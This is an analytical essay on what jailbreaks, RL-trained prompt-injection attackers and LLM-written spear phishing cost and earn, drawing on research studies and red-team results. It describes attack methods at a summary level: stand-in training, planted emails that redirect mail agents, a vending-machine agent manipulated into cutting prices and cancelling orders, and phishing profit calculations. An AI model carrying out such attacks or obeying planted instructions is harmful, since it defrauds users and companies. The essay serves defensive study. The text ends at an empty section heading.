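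These error rates may not hold for any particular jailbreak. For the two models that often complied, FAR.AI chose a sample in which the grader had passed half the answers and failed half, whereas a strong or weak jailbreak would produce a different mix. Ten jailbreaks met the threshold in biology on Grok 4.3, an earlier version. Grader errors also can't fully explain the biology results, because even without a jailbreak, Google's filters blocked at least 97% of the biology requests before Gemini could answer, and Grok's blocked more than 80%. Still, missed successes were so much more common than false ones that the true prices for Grok and Gemini are probably lower than the published ones.

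### Building effort into the success rate

Other researchers have tried to account for effort without using dollars. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a small model to consider where a conversation is heading before it answers, and measured how much harder this made it to jailbreak. They use the cost per success, with effort in place of money:

cost per success = average effort per request / share of requests that succeed

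Dividing the cost with the defence by the cost without it gives a multiplier for the defence.

Counting only attempts per request would understate the defence's benefit, because the defence also reduced the share of requests that succeeded. Against one automated attacker limited to ten attempts per request, it raised the average number of attempts from 3.5 to 8.0, a factor of 2.3, and lowered the success rate from 90.8% to 38.3%. Attempts per success therefore rose from 3.9 to 20.9, a factor of 5.4.

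Across seven other attacks, which spread a request over a conversation, the multiplier ranged from 3.1 to 122. The highest figure comes from an attack whose success rate fell from 86.7% to 1.7% of 120 requests, or only two successes. A third success would have cut the multiplier to about 80. Attackers can also switch methods, so if all seven attacks cost about the same before the defence, 3.1 is a better measure of the defence's value than 122.

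It is unclear whether they do cost the same, because Miah and colleagues measured effort in different units, counting conversation turns for some attacks and whole attempts or search steps for others. Each multiplier is a ratio, so both the units and the absolute cost cancel out. If a success originally cost one cent, a 122-fold increase would raise the cost to $1.22, which would deter few attackers.

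Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, instead take something off each success for the calls it required. Their reasoning is that every call gives the operator another chance to notice the attack. A success after K extra calls, with a limit of N, scores

1 − 0.2 × (K/N)²

and a failure scores zero. The 0.2 is their own choice, and it means that no success can score below 0.8. An attack that succeeds on every request but always uses up its whole allowance would get 80%, the same as one that succeeds immediately on four requests out of five. Their score also leaves out what the attacker spends on failures.

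The size of the discount also depends on the chosen limit. Ten extra calls reduce the credit for a success by 5 percentage points when the limit is 20, but by only 0.03 points when it is 250. In Menon and Cheng's tests on small, older models, one method with a limit of 20 steps always used all 20, and its scores were exactly 80% of its success rates, so a 60% success rate became a score of 48%. The discount therefore doesn't show how early that method might have succeeded. Menon and Cheng recommend reporting their score alongside the ordinary success rate, and the score would be hard to interpret otherwise.

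None of these measures covers what the attacker gains. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks modelled on the one for software flaws. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the scale would grade jailbreaks by the capability they give an attacker, their scope and how easy they are to use. Price relates mainly to ease of use. FAR.AI's test for universal jailbreaks covers part of scope, but Timm and colleagues did not check whether the answers were accurate.

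The price could change considerably if jailbreaks made models less accurate. Gleave described one experiment in which accuracy fell by as much as 92%, and more recent work at Anthropic in which newer models lost almost no accuracy. He concluded that defenders shouldn't count on jailbroken models giving bad answers.

### The price of the weakest adequate model

An attacker who meets a refusal can try another company's model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* concludes from this that the security of the whole system depends on the weakest models within reach. In terms of price, the attacker pays

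the lowest (jailbreak price + running cost) among models good enough for the task

FAR.AI estimates that the cheapest chemistry jailbreak among the four models is Grok's, at $102. Making Fable 5 ten times harder to break would not change that price. Improving Grok alone would raise it to at most $307, because attackers would then switch to Gemini. This supports FAR.AI's proposal for a minimum standard that every developer has to meet.

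But a cheap jailbreak is no use if the model can't do the job. Attackers could also turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two of these with closed models. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and further behind on the network attack.

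Safeguards barely hindered these tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks but complied when the testers asked again. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reported that low-skill attackers succeeded against the same model 98% to 100% of the time, and that a published jailbreak for its predecessor still worked unchanged. An attacker who uses that jailbreak doesn't have to pay to find one.

Newer open-weight models have not closed this gap. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% once the researchers had bypassed its safeguards. Gleave said that FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open-weight model.

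Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. A long attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Strong safeguards on the leading closed models therefore hardly raise an attacker's costs for hacking that needs only last year's capabilities.

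Safeguards delay attackers whose work needs the best current model. These attackers can pay to break a well-defended model or wait for a weaker one to catch up, which takes four to seven months by AISI's estimate. Defenders can use those months to repair their systems. The wait may be longer for the most recent capabilities, because two closed models made unusually large advances in April 2026 and AISI did not assume that open-weight models would repeat them. The simulated network had no active defenders.

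If a cyber jailbreak costs $206 on Grok and $14,200 on Fable 5 (taking FAR.AI's bound at face value), an attacker who can't wait gains from choosing Fable 5 only if the stronger model is worth about $14,000 more to them. That difference is $14 per use over 1,000 uses, but $1,400 per use if the developer patches the jailbreak after ten.

AISI measured only hacking, and its results don't carry over to biology. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four closed models it tested, which suggests that open-weight models are the cheapest option there. Compliance rates don't measure whether those models' help would be good enough. Gleave expects that if every American developer adopted the best safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China.

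People evade access restrictions, which could otherwise keep attackers away from a capable model even when a jailbreak for it exists. Anthropic doesn't allow accounts in China, but Gleave said that everyone he knows there has one and resellers make it cheap to get around a ban. He suggested requiring a minimum deposit, which would make each replacement account more expensive without asking for identification.

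Newer models have replaced those in FAR.AI's July tests, but differences between companies remain. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026, the chance for chemical weapons was 5.7% on Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and for biological weapons it was 6.2% and 2.9%. These two- to fourfold gaps are much smaller than the hundredfold range in FAR.AI's prices, but the two measures differ. A universal jailbreak must meet a 75% threshold, so a moderate difference in average success can mean many universal jailbreaks on one model and none on another.

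Prompt injection gives the attacker less choice of model than jailbreaking does, because the victim chooses the model. An attacker targeting one particular company has to beat whatever agent that company runs, but an attacker with thousands of possible victims can look for those with the weakest agents. A company that hardens its own agent may therefore escape attack because others are easier targets. A developer that hardens its model against jailbreaks, by contrast, can't protect the public from misuse of a competitor's model.

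## Experiments with attackers trained by reinforcement learning

A program that searches for a jailbreak or an injection can learn from each refusal, but it usually starts the next search without what it learned. Training stores those lessons in the attacking model's weights. This raises the attacker's fixed cost, F, but also raises the success rate, p, of every later attempt. Whether training is worth the cost depends on how many successes the attacker wants, how badly an untrained attacker would do, and whether the skill works on targets other than the training target.

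### How an attacker learns from failed attempts

In reinforcement learning, a model writes a batch of attempts at the same goal, and a program scores each one, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training software then adjusts the model's weights to make text like the successes more likely and text like the failures less likely. After thousands of batches, the model routinely writes the kinds of attacks it once found only by chance. Nobody has to supply examples of good attacks or explain why the bad ones failed.

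Reinforcement learning is well suited to training attackers against agents because software can check an agent's actions cheaply and reliably. When a second model has to judge whether the target's text is harmful, the attacker may learn to fool the judge instead of the target.

The attacker learns nothing from a batch in which every attempt fails, because there is no success to compare with the failures. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with chance s. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, give the chance that a batch of K attempts contains at least one success and one failure as

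1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

With 15 attempts per batch, the chance of at least one success is 14% when s is 1%, but only 0.15% when s is 0.01%. At 2 cents per attempt, a batch costs 30 cents, so the attacker pays about $2 for each useful batch in the first case and $200 in the second. A robust target therefore raises the cost of both training and attacking. Researchers have found ways to reduce the training cost, such as giving partial credit for failures that came close or practicing on easier targets.

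### SLINGSHOT

In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) trained a small open-weight model called SLINGSHOT to manipulate a model more than four times its size. The larger model acted as a company's agent in a simulated office, with access to email, bank accounts and other tools. SLINGSHOT had no tools and could only talk to the agent, like an outsider who writes to a company's automated assistant. An attempt succeeded if the agent carried out a specific forbidden action, such as giving out a customer's private details.

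SLINGSHOT was trained on 70 tasks and tested on 41 others, chosen because the untrained model had succeeded in at most 6% of attempts and the target agent had usually refused. Training raised the share of successful attempts on these 41 tasks from 1.7% to 67.0%. The expected share of tasks solved within ten attempts rose from 15.0% to 80.4%. On tasks solved at least once, the average number of attempts to the first success fell from 52.3 to 1.3. The work took 156 GPU-hours, or about 39 hours on four Nvidia A100s, data-centre chips introduced in 2020.

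The 67.0% was measured on only 41 tasks, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 55% to 77%. Nellessen and Kachman made their tasks by changing names and details in a smaller set of handwritten scenarios, so some test tasks may closely resemble training tasks.

Most of the improvement seems to have come from the program's check. A judge model also scored the quality of each attempt during training, but the success rate still reached 58.5% without those scores. Letting the attacker send three messages instead of one made little difference. The best success rate during training was 77.4% with three messages and 73.1% with one, and the messages were only about 70 tokens long. Limiting the length of conversations would therefore have done little to protect this agent.

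### When training pays for itself

Assume that a GPU-hour costs $2 and an attempt 2 cents. Training then costs 156 × $2 = $312. Afterwards each success takes 51 fewer attempts, which saves 51 × $0.02 = $1.02. The break-even point is

$312 / $1.02 ≈ 306 successes

The untrained model is cheaper for an attacker who wants 50 successes. For 10,000 successes, the trained model costs $572 in total, compared with $10,460 for the untrained one.

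This comparison is weaker than it looks because each average counts only the tasks that attacker solved. The untrained attacker's 52.3 leaves out every task it failed in all 100 attempts, and SLINGSHOT's 1.3 leaves out every task it never solved, so the two figures describe different sets of tasks. The published rates suggest that SLINGSHOT solved 33 of the 41 tasks. On each of the other eight, 100 attempts would have cost $2 without a success.

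Counting all attempts on all tasks avoids this problem. An attacker who spreads attempts evenly needs about 59 attempts per success before training and 1.5 after it, so training breaks even after 272 successes. That is close to 306, but it still assumes the attacker wants these particular tasks, which were chosen for being hard. On the 70 training tasks, the untrained model succeeded in 6% to 20% of attempts, so it needed 5 to 17 attempts per success. Even if training reduced that to 1.3, it would save only 7 to 31 cents per success, and the attacker would need about 1,000 to 4,200 successes to recover the $312. Conversely, if an untrained attacker would practically never succeed, training may be the only way to succeed, and its worth depends on V, the value of a success.

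The $312 covers one training run, but not any failed runs or the time of the people who designed the system. It also depends on a target that costs nothing extra to query. SLINGSHOT's training used 460 rounds of 256 attempts, or about 118,000 in total, against an open-weight model on the researchers' own chips. Through a paid service at 2 cents each, the same attempts would cost about $2,355, and the attacker would need about 2,300 successes to recover the query fees alone.

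### How many attempts training takes

Other systems need far fewer attempts. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) built AutoInject, which trains afresh for each pair of a user's task and an attacker's goal. It stops when the attack works without spoiling the user's task, or after 260 attempts. They tested it on AgentDojo, a standard simulation of an assistant with email, banking, travel and chat tools. AutoInject succeeded on 58.0% of pairs against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.5% against GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. The best of six handwritten templates succeeded on 23.6% and 1.6%, respectively. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, AutoInject succeeded 21.9% of the time and the templates never succeeded.

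Since each failed pair uses up the full 260 attempts, a success took between 190 and 450 attempts on Gemini and between 2,000 and 2,260 on GPT-5-nano. At 2 cents per attempt, a success costs $4 to $9 on Gemini and $40 to $45 on GPT-5-nano. An attacker who wants a single valuable success might accept those prices, but they make most small frauds unprofitable.

*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trains one attacker and then uses it on every task, which takes more effort at the start and less later. Training took 15,000 attempts on 100 examples. The target was Meta-SecAlign-8B, a smaller hardened model, and the tests covered 13 sets of tasks, such as answering questions about documents. The attacker succeeded in 87% of single attempts and in practically every case within ten attempts, although it had trained on only one of the 13 sets.

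*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) describes an earlier system, RL-Hammer, which is trained against an unprotected model and a protected one at the same time. In the same tests, it needed about 30,000 training attempts and succeeded in 48% of single attempts and in 70% of cases within ten attempts. Three methods that search without training made 44 to 114 attempts per case but succeeded in only 11% to 21% of cases.

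| System | What it trains | Attempts in training | Target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLINGSHOT | One attacker for all tasks | About 118,000 | Qwen2.5-32B | 67.0% of attempts |
| AutoInject | A new attacker for each pair | Up to 260 per pair | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.0% of pairs |
| AutoInject | A new attacker for each pair | Up to 260 per pair | GPT-5-nano | 11.5% of pairs |
| RL-Hammer | One attacker for all tasks | About 30,000 | Meta-SecAlign-8B | 48% of attempts |
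| PISmith | One attacker for all tasks | 15,000 | Meta-SecAlign-8B | 87% of attempts |

PISmith makes up for its training after far fewer successes than SLINGSHOT does. The most efficient untrained search took about 274 attempts per success, while PISmith, once trained, took 1.15. Counting only attempts, PISmith makes up for the 15,000 used in training after about 55 successes. Adding $312 for chips, as for SLINGSHOT, would raise that to 112. The main reason for the difference is that an untrained attacker needed 274 attempts per success in the PISmith experiment but only 52 in the SLINGSHOT experiment. Training is thus most worthwhile against well-defended targets, as long as the attacker can get some successes to learn from.

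The rates in the table come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems. In PISmith's document tasks, a judge model checked whether the target had followed the planted instruction, which is easier to achieve than a complete action with the right recipient and amount. On AgentDojo, which requires such actions, PISmith succeeded against GPT-5-nano in 24% of single attempts and in 38% of cases when allowed ten attempts. Training the attacker on a wider range of tasks raised those figures to 52% and 75%. GPT-5-nano had looked much more secure than it was because the first attacker was trained on too narrow a range of tasks.

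Chen and colleagues also rewarded AutoInject when the agent finished the user's own task. GPT-5-nano completed 90% of its users' tasks under attack, compared with 80% without an attack. A user whose task gets done has little reason to look for a problem. But outside attackers can't normally see whether a user's task succeeded, so they would have to train for this in their own test environment.

### The real target or a stand-in

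Practising on a commercial model costs money and leaves a record with the company that runs it. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) puts a typical training run at about 10,000 attempts, which can cost more than $100 on a model such as GPT-5. That is a small sum for a criminal business, and the record may be the bigger problem. If we again assume that 1% of attempts lead to a ban and a new account costs $5, replacing accounts over the whole run would cost $500, several times as much as the attempts.

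Training against an open-weight stand-in avoids paying for queries to the target and leaving a record of them, but the attack then has to transfer. Without any practice on either model, SLINGSHOT succeeded in 56.0% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 39.2% against Meta-SecAlign-8B, but an untrained attacker with no advice on strategy already succeeded in 40.7% and 20.0%. On Gemini, training saved about 1.3 cents per success, so it would take about 23,000 successes to recover the $312 spent on training. The 39.2% also does not measure Meta-SecAlign's defence as designed, because Nellessen and Kachman ran the model without the separate channel for untrusted text on which its protection relies. They argue that many real agents would treat a conversation in the same way.

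On three other models, GPT-5 Nano, Claude Haiku 3 and Llama 4 Maverick, SLINGSHOT succeeded in at most 1% of attempts, less often than an untrained attacker given some advice on strategy. GPT-5 Nano refused 99% of the time. Training on its practice target seems to have made SLINGSHOT's attacks easier for these models to recognise.

More recent results are worse for defenders. The targets in *Climbing the Hill* were GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, which OpenAI introduced as cheaper alternatives to its flagship at the time, Sol. The attacker was an open-weight model with only 4 billion parameters. When Yin, Jin and colleagues trained it directly on Luna or Terra, using either PISmith or RL-Hammer, it never succeeded, so it had no successes to learn from. They then trained it on a series of increasingly robust models. After that, it succeeded within ten attempts in 93.8% of cases against Luna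 and 45.0% against Terra. With a single attempt, the rates were 69.6% and 18.3%.

Choosing the practice models takes some trial and error. The attacker's success rate against Luna within ten attempts was 87.5% with one choice of first model and only 1.4% with another. Even so, the cost is probably modest. If each of three stages took 15,000 attempts, as PISmith's training did, the series would take 45,000 attempts and cost $900 at 2 cents each. Agents that take many steps per task would cost more.

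The attacker trained this way also transferred to other models better than SLINGSHOT did. With no further practice, it succeeded within ten attempts in 47.3% of cases against the newer GPT-6 Luna, and in between 21.8% and 95.4% of cases against five other models. Before training, the same model had succeeded in almost none, so the improvement here came from the training. Success rates varied widely by type of task. Against GPT-6 Luna, the rate was 80% on software tasks like those the attacker had practised on and 15% on shopping tasks.

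*Agent Against Agent* reports that trained attackers often transfer only to a limited extent, and when Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks on a different model, only 12% worked. Part of the explanation may be that they replayed fixed texts, whereas a trained attacker writes a new text for each case. Practice on several models may also have taught this attacker more general skills than SLINGSHOT could learn from one. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

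An attacker's training can also transfer to an updated version of its target. After extra training on Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, the attacker succeeded within ten attempts in 82.3% of cases, up from 35.5%. Meta then released version 1.3 and reported that it resisted injections better, but the same attacker, with no new training, still succeeded in 73.9% of cases. In the simplest version of the formulas, a patch makes the attacker pay F again, but an attacker who keeps nine-tenths of an earlier success rate may not need to do so for a while.

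### High success rates without a price

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers as attackers. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Many of the original tests had reported attack success rates near zero, so the results were strong evidence that those tests had used attackers who were too weak.

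They set no tight limit on computing, however, so their results do not measure how much an attack costs. One defence might raise the cost per success from 10 cents to $500, and another might raise it only to 20 cents. An attacker with an ample budget would break both, and may succeed more than 90% of the time against each. Yet the first defence would make nearly all fraud against ordinary people unprofitable, while the second would deter hardly anyone. The difference matters much less for a bank or a government office, where one success may be worth millions.

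It is also hard to work out afterwards what the attacks cost. Yin, Geng and colleagues point out that Nasr and colleagues did not fully disclose how their trained attacker worked. Chen and colleagues say that the attacker in the search experiments could see the target's full output, which somebody who plants text on a web page normally can't. Anyone choosing between defences would need the same tests repeated at several fixed budgets.

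### Developers as attackers

Companies that make agents also train attackers to find weaknesses before criminals do. In 2025, OpenAI built one for its Atlas browser that could lead the browser's agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent read a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. Some attacks used strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. OpenAI did not publish a success rate or computing cost, so the work shows that such attacks exist but not how hard they are to find.

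Its successor, GPT-Red, started from GPT-5.5 and trained with roughly the computing power that OpenAI devotes to the reinforcement learning of its main products (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). The defending models trained at the same time, so the attacker had to keep finding new weaknesses as they closed the old ones. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that the attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1 in a copy of a public competition, compared with 13% for human testers.

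GPT-Red's advantage was largest where attacks were hard to find. On ten data-theft tasks, an ordinary GPT-5.5 with the same tools kept pace with GPT-Red on the easy ones but then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones. This fits the break-even calculations, in which training brought little return on easy targets.

GPT-Red also manipulated a live AI agent, which ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, after practicing on a simulation that closely copied it. GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 as well, and to cancel another customer's order. An outsider would first have to build such a copy, which is easy if the agent is a product anyone can buy and much harder if it is a company's internal system.

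OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In another run of the competition scenarios, GPT-Red's success rate against the new model was below 4%. Against Sol, 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections worked. In a direct injection, the attacker writes to the model as a user and tries to override the developer's instructions.

Yin, Jin and colleagues published their results on Luna and Terra about two months later. Their results are compatible with the earlier ones because they used different tasks, did not test Sol and set the models to a medium level of reasoning. But a low success rate for the developer's own attacker does not guarantee a low rate for somebody else's. One reason, according to *PIPETTE* (2026), is that trained attackers can settle on a narrow, repetitive set of attacks, so a model that practises against them may learn to resist only that set. Wallace and colleagues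 got similarly repetitive attacks when they trained against a single defender, and found that a varied group of defenders produced more varied attacks.

OpenAI expects to stay ahead of outsiders because it can see inside its models, knows its own defences and has a lot of computing power. Outsiders also have some of this valuable access. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker that could revise its drafts after seeing the defender's response did better than one that made the same number of independent attempts. Anyone with an account can revise attacks in this way, but more slowly and without seeing the agent's hidden reasoning. OpenAI has not quantified how much seeing that reasoning helps.

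OpenAI has far more computing power than outside attackers, yet a 4-billion-parameter attacker model successfully attacked two of its models. Part of the reason is that the developer has to find every kind of attack worth stopping, while an outsider needs only one that works and earns more than it cost.

The developer's clearest advantage is that it can train its defences before release. Outsiders who practised directly on Luna and Terra had no success, which is the result a defender wants. They succeeded only because they could practise on weaker models, including older ones from OpenAI. Hardening or withdrawing those models would remove some of the intermediate steps, though nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Robustness also seems to matter most in the cheaper models, which companies are likely to choose for reading large volumes of mail and web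 pages. Luna, the cheapest in its family, was by far the easier to break of the two models that Yin, Jin and colleagues attacked.

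## Phishing trials on people and on AI agents that read mail

Researchers have to measure attacks on people by sending them messages and counting the clicks, so they get far fewer attempts to learn from than a program gets when it attacks another program. One team also recorded what its messages cost, which lets readers compare human and automated attackers in dollars. Others have since run larger trials of this kind and tested agents that read mail or shop for their users.

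### A trial on 101 people

For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people in and around universities, offering each a $5 gift card or donation. The participants stated their affiliation and field of work and expected targeted marketing emails. The researchers did not tell them that the emails would be phishing or that anyone would track their clicks.

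The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. The first received an ordinary phishing email, and 12% clicked the link. The second received an email written by human experts, and 54% clicked. For the third, an automated tool looked up each person on the web and wrote a personal email using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 54% clicked. The fourth group's emails came from the same tool, but a person could correct them before they were sent, and 56% clicked.

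The tool found accurate and useful information about 88% of its targets and mistook 4% for somebody else. When the researchers did the same work by hand for four targets, they spent about 34 minutes on each, 23 on research and 10 on writing. The tool did it for about four cents in computing. Human corrections added little, since most changed only a few words.

Each group had about 25 people, so one click changes a group's click rate by about four percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the automated emails' click rate runs from about 35% to 71%. The automated emails clearly did better than ordinary phishing, but the trial was too small to show that they did as well as the experts' emails.

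The comparison with the experts is also uneven. The experts wrote one email for their whole group, about research jobs open to all fields, while the tool wrote a different email for each person. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), also reports that a formatting error changed how the link appeared in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Oddly, 72% of the people who got the faulty version clicked, which leaves about 5 clicks from the other 13 people, or 38%.

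### From clicks to profit

Heiding and colleagues then estimated what an attacker would earn:

profit per email = payoff × click rate × conversion rate − wage × time − fixed cost per email

The conversion rate is the share of clicks that end in money for the attacker. They took a payoff of $136 from industry estimates and a typical conversion rate of 2.35% from online marketing. An automated email then brings in, before costs,

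$136 × 0.538 × 0.0235 ≈ $1.72

The email costs 5 cents, 4 for computing and 1 for web domains, which attackers have to keep replacing because spam filters block overused ones. Heiding and colleagues also count one minute of human time, which costs 9 cents at $5.47 an hour, the average Russian wage they used for a low-wage attacker. That leaves a profit of $1.58. An expert's email brings in $1.73 but takes half an hour, worth $2.74 at that wage, so it loses about a dollar.

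| Kind of email | Human time counted per email | Hourly profit at the low wage | Hourly profit at the US wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing | 15 minutes | −$4.00 | −$33.10 |
| Written by experts | 30 minutes | −$2.00 | −$31.10 |
| Fully automated | 1 minute | $94.80 | $65.70 |
| Automated, with human help | 4 minutes 24 seconds | $36.50 | $7.40 |

A negative figure means the attacker would earn more in an ordinary job. In the earlier formulas, each click counts as a success worth $136 × 0.0235 = $3.20. Each click costs the low-wage attacker about 26 cents with the automated tool and $5.06 with an expert.

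The tool is a further fixed cost, which Heiding and colleagues put at $16,120 for 260 hours of an engineer's time. At a profit of $1.58 per email, an attacker would have to target 10,213 people to break even. That number falls to 2,859 at the highest conversion rate in their marketing data (7.9%) and rises to 54,123 at the lowest (0.6%). The journal version uses a global average wage of $2.25 instead, which lowers the three figures to 9,878, 2,832 and 45,860. The wage makes little difference because the automated attack uses so little labour.

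### Weak points in the profit estimate

The conversion rate matters much more, and nobody has measured it for phishing. The 7.9% conversion rate comes from food and drink, and the 0.6% rate from real estate. Somebody who follows a link to a food shop probably wants to buy food, whereas a phishing victim has to give away something valuable without noticing, and the attacker then has to make use of it. Automated emails would cover their running costs if about one click in 520 brought in money, compared with one in 27 for experts' emails.

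Heiding and colleagues also leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and they acknowledge that this inflates their profit estimates. Herley's argument about mules suggests that the overestimate could be large. If mules and other helpers took 90% of the $136, the attacker would earn only 3 cents per automated email and would need more than half a million recipients to pay for the tool.

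The estimate understates the human attacker's earnings because it counts 30 minutes of expert work for every recipient, although one email served the whole group. If those 30 minutes are spread over 24 recipients, the expert earns about $77 an hour at the low wage, not far below the machine's $94.80. Spreading the time this way works only if one email suits everyone, and Heiding and colleagues doubt that it would for a larger and more varied audience. The 15 minutes for ordinary phishing are even less realistic, because an attacker can write one generic email and send it to millions.

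The estimated development cost is probably too high now, since coding agents can do much of the work. If the tool took 26 hours to build instead of 260, the break-even audiences would be a tenth as large. But the estimate also assumes that victims never adapt, and Heiding and colleagues warn that the large profits may last only until people and companies change their habits.

### Larger trials

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test on 7,741 employees of a German university. Given only email addresses, their software found public information about 4,010 of the employees. Small open-weight models running on the researchers' own hardware turned that information into profiles and personalized emails. A researcher with phishing experience wrote to 100 people by hand, using the same kind of information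 and spending seven minutes on each.

The last two columns of the table combine the click rates with Heiding and colleagues' figures for payoff, typical conversion rate, low wage and domain costs (one cent per email). The personalised automated emails cost another 3 cents each, and nobody checks them.

| Kind of email | Recipients | Share who clicked | Cost per click | Profit per recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
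| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% | $0.24 | $0.12 |
| Generic, written by a model | 2,165 | 3.7% | $0.27 | $0.11 |
| Personalised by models | 3,310 | 10.0% | $0.40 | $0.28 |
| Personalised by a researcher | 100 | 24.2% | $2.68 | $0.13 |

The trial confirms that software can personalise phishing for a few cents per email and that this raises the click rate, but it doesn't confirm the 54% click rate or the tie with human experts. At 28 cents per recipient, an attacker would need about 58,000 recipients to recover the $16,120, and nearly 390,000 at the lowest conversion rate, both far more than a single university could provide.

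Generic phishing has the lowest cost per click, so an attacker with unlimited addresses and little money would still choose it. Personalising pays when the number of targets is limited, because it earns more from each one. At these click rates, a human writer earns more per recipient than the software only for richer victims, when the payoff exceeds about $180 at the low wage or $1,200 at the US wage. Personalised software therefore does best on the middle range of victims that Hazell expected attackers to move into, and the upper limit of that range depends on how well the software writes.

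Personalisation may also have helped less than the table suggests. Everyone who received a personalised email had public information online, but most of those who received generic emails did not. Among people with public information, model-written generic emails had a click rate of about 7% and human-written ones about 5%. Against those figures, personalising raised clicks by a factor of 1.5 to 2, rather than nearly 3. (These comparison groups had only about 100 people for each level of information, so the factor is uncertain.)

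More information about a victim did not make the emails work better. The click rate was 12.7% among people with the least information online, 12.1% in the middle group and 6.3% among those with the most. Czybik and colleagues found that when the models had more material, less of it appeared in the emails, and the messages became vaguer. People with large public profiles may also be more cautious. By contrast, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, a 2026 rating experiment, found that people rated model-written emails as less suspicious the more personal they seemed, but the participants only gave opinions and made no real decisions.

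Differences between the two trials could explain much of the gap between 54% and 10%. The German university had warned its staff that phishing exercises were coming and told them to delete anything suspicious, while Heiding and colleagues' volunteers had signed up to receive emails. Czybik and colleagues, who regard their 10% as a lower bound, also used much weaker models than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The university let their emails past its spam filter, but this probably made little difference, since the filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 when they tested it.

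Other trials suggest that model quality matters. Schneier on Security's *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* describes an earlier experiment with 112 people, in which 37% clicked on emails written by GPT-4 and 74% on emails that people had written using an established method. Hoxhunt, a company that sells security training, has compared its own AI system with human testers since 2023. That year, 2.9% of recipients fell for the AI's emails and 4.2% for the human ones, according to Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025*. By March 2025, SecurityWeek reports, the AI's emails were 24% more effective than the human ones. Part of the improvement came from replacing a single prompt with a system of agents. Hoxhunt has an interest in making the threat look serious, but AI emails also improved relative to human ones between Heiding and colleagues'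 two trials.

Hoxhunt's low absolute rates also limit what each email earns. At 2.9%, an automated email would bring in 9 cents under the typical assumptions. That would cover the computing and the domains, but not a minute of a person's time to check the email.

### Letting a model judge the mail

A language model can also read the mail on the victim's behalf. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet how suspicious 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones were. It flagged 97.25% of the phishing emails and none of the legitimate ones. It missed about ten, all among the 53 ordinary phishing emails taken from public collections and an author's inbox. It caught every phishing email written by a model, including those that had fooled participants.

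Eighteen legitimate emails are too few to measure the false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 15%, a test of 18 emails would have about a one-in-twenty chance of producing no false alarms. At that rate, someone who receives 50 legitimate emails a day would lose seven or eight of them. Results also depended heavily on the model. OpenAI's GPT-4o flagged only 15% of the automated emails from the trial, and it wrongly flagged 2 of the 18 legitimate ones.

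Claude often gave the sender's address as its reason for suspicion, and participants who distrusted an email most often gave the same reason. An attacker who has taken over a colleague's account removes that clue, so a detector would have to judge the email by its content. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested such internal emails on people at a large public university and found that those written by models worked about as well as those written by humans, including when they seemed to come from a supervisor.

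Heiding and colleagues estimate that screening costs between $3 and $9 per 1,000 emails. They conclude that most models would already prevent more losses than they cost to run, but this depends on how common attacks are. If a phishing email costs its victim $1.72 on average, the same as it earns the attacker, screening breaks even when about one email in 560 is an attack at the lower price, or one in 190 at the higher price. Victims often lose more than attackers gain, which would make screening worthwhile at lower rates of attack. But if only 10% of people click, as at the German university, attacks would have to be about five times as common for screening to break even.

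### An agent that reads and answers mail

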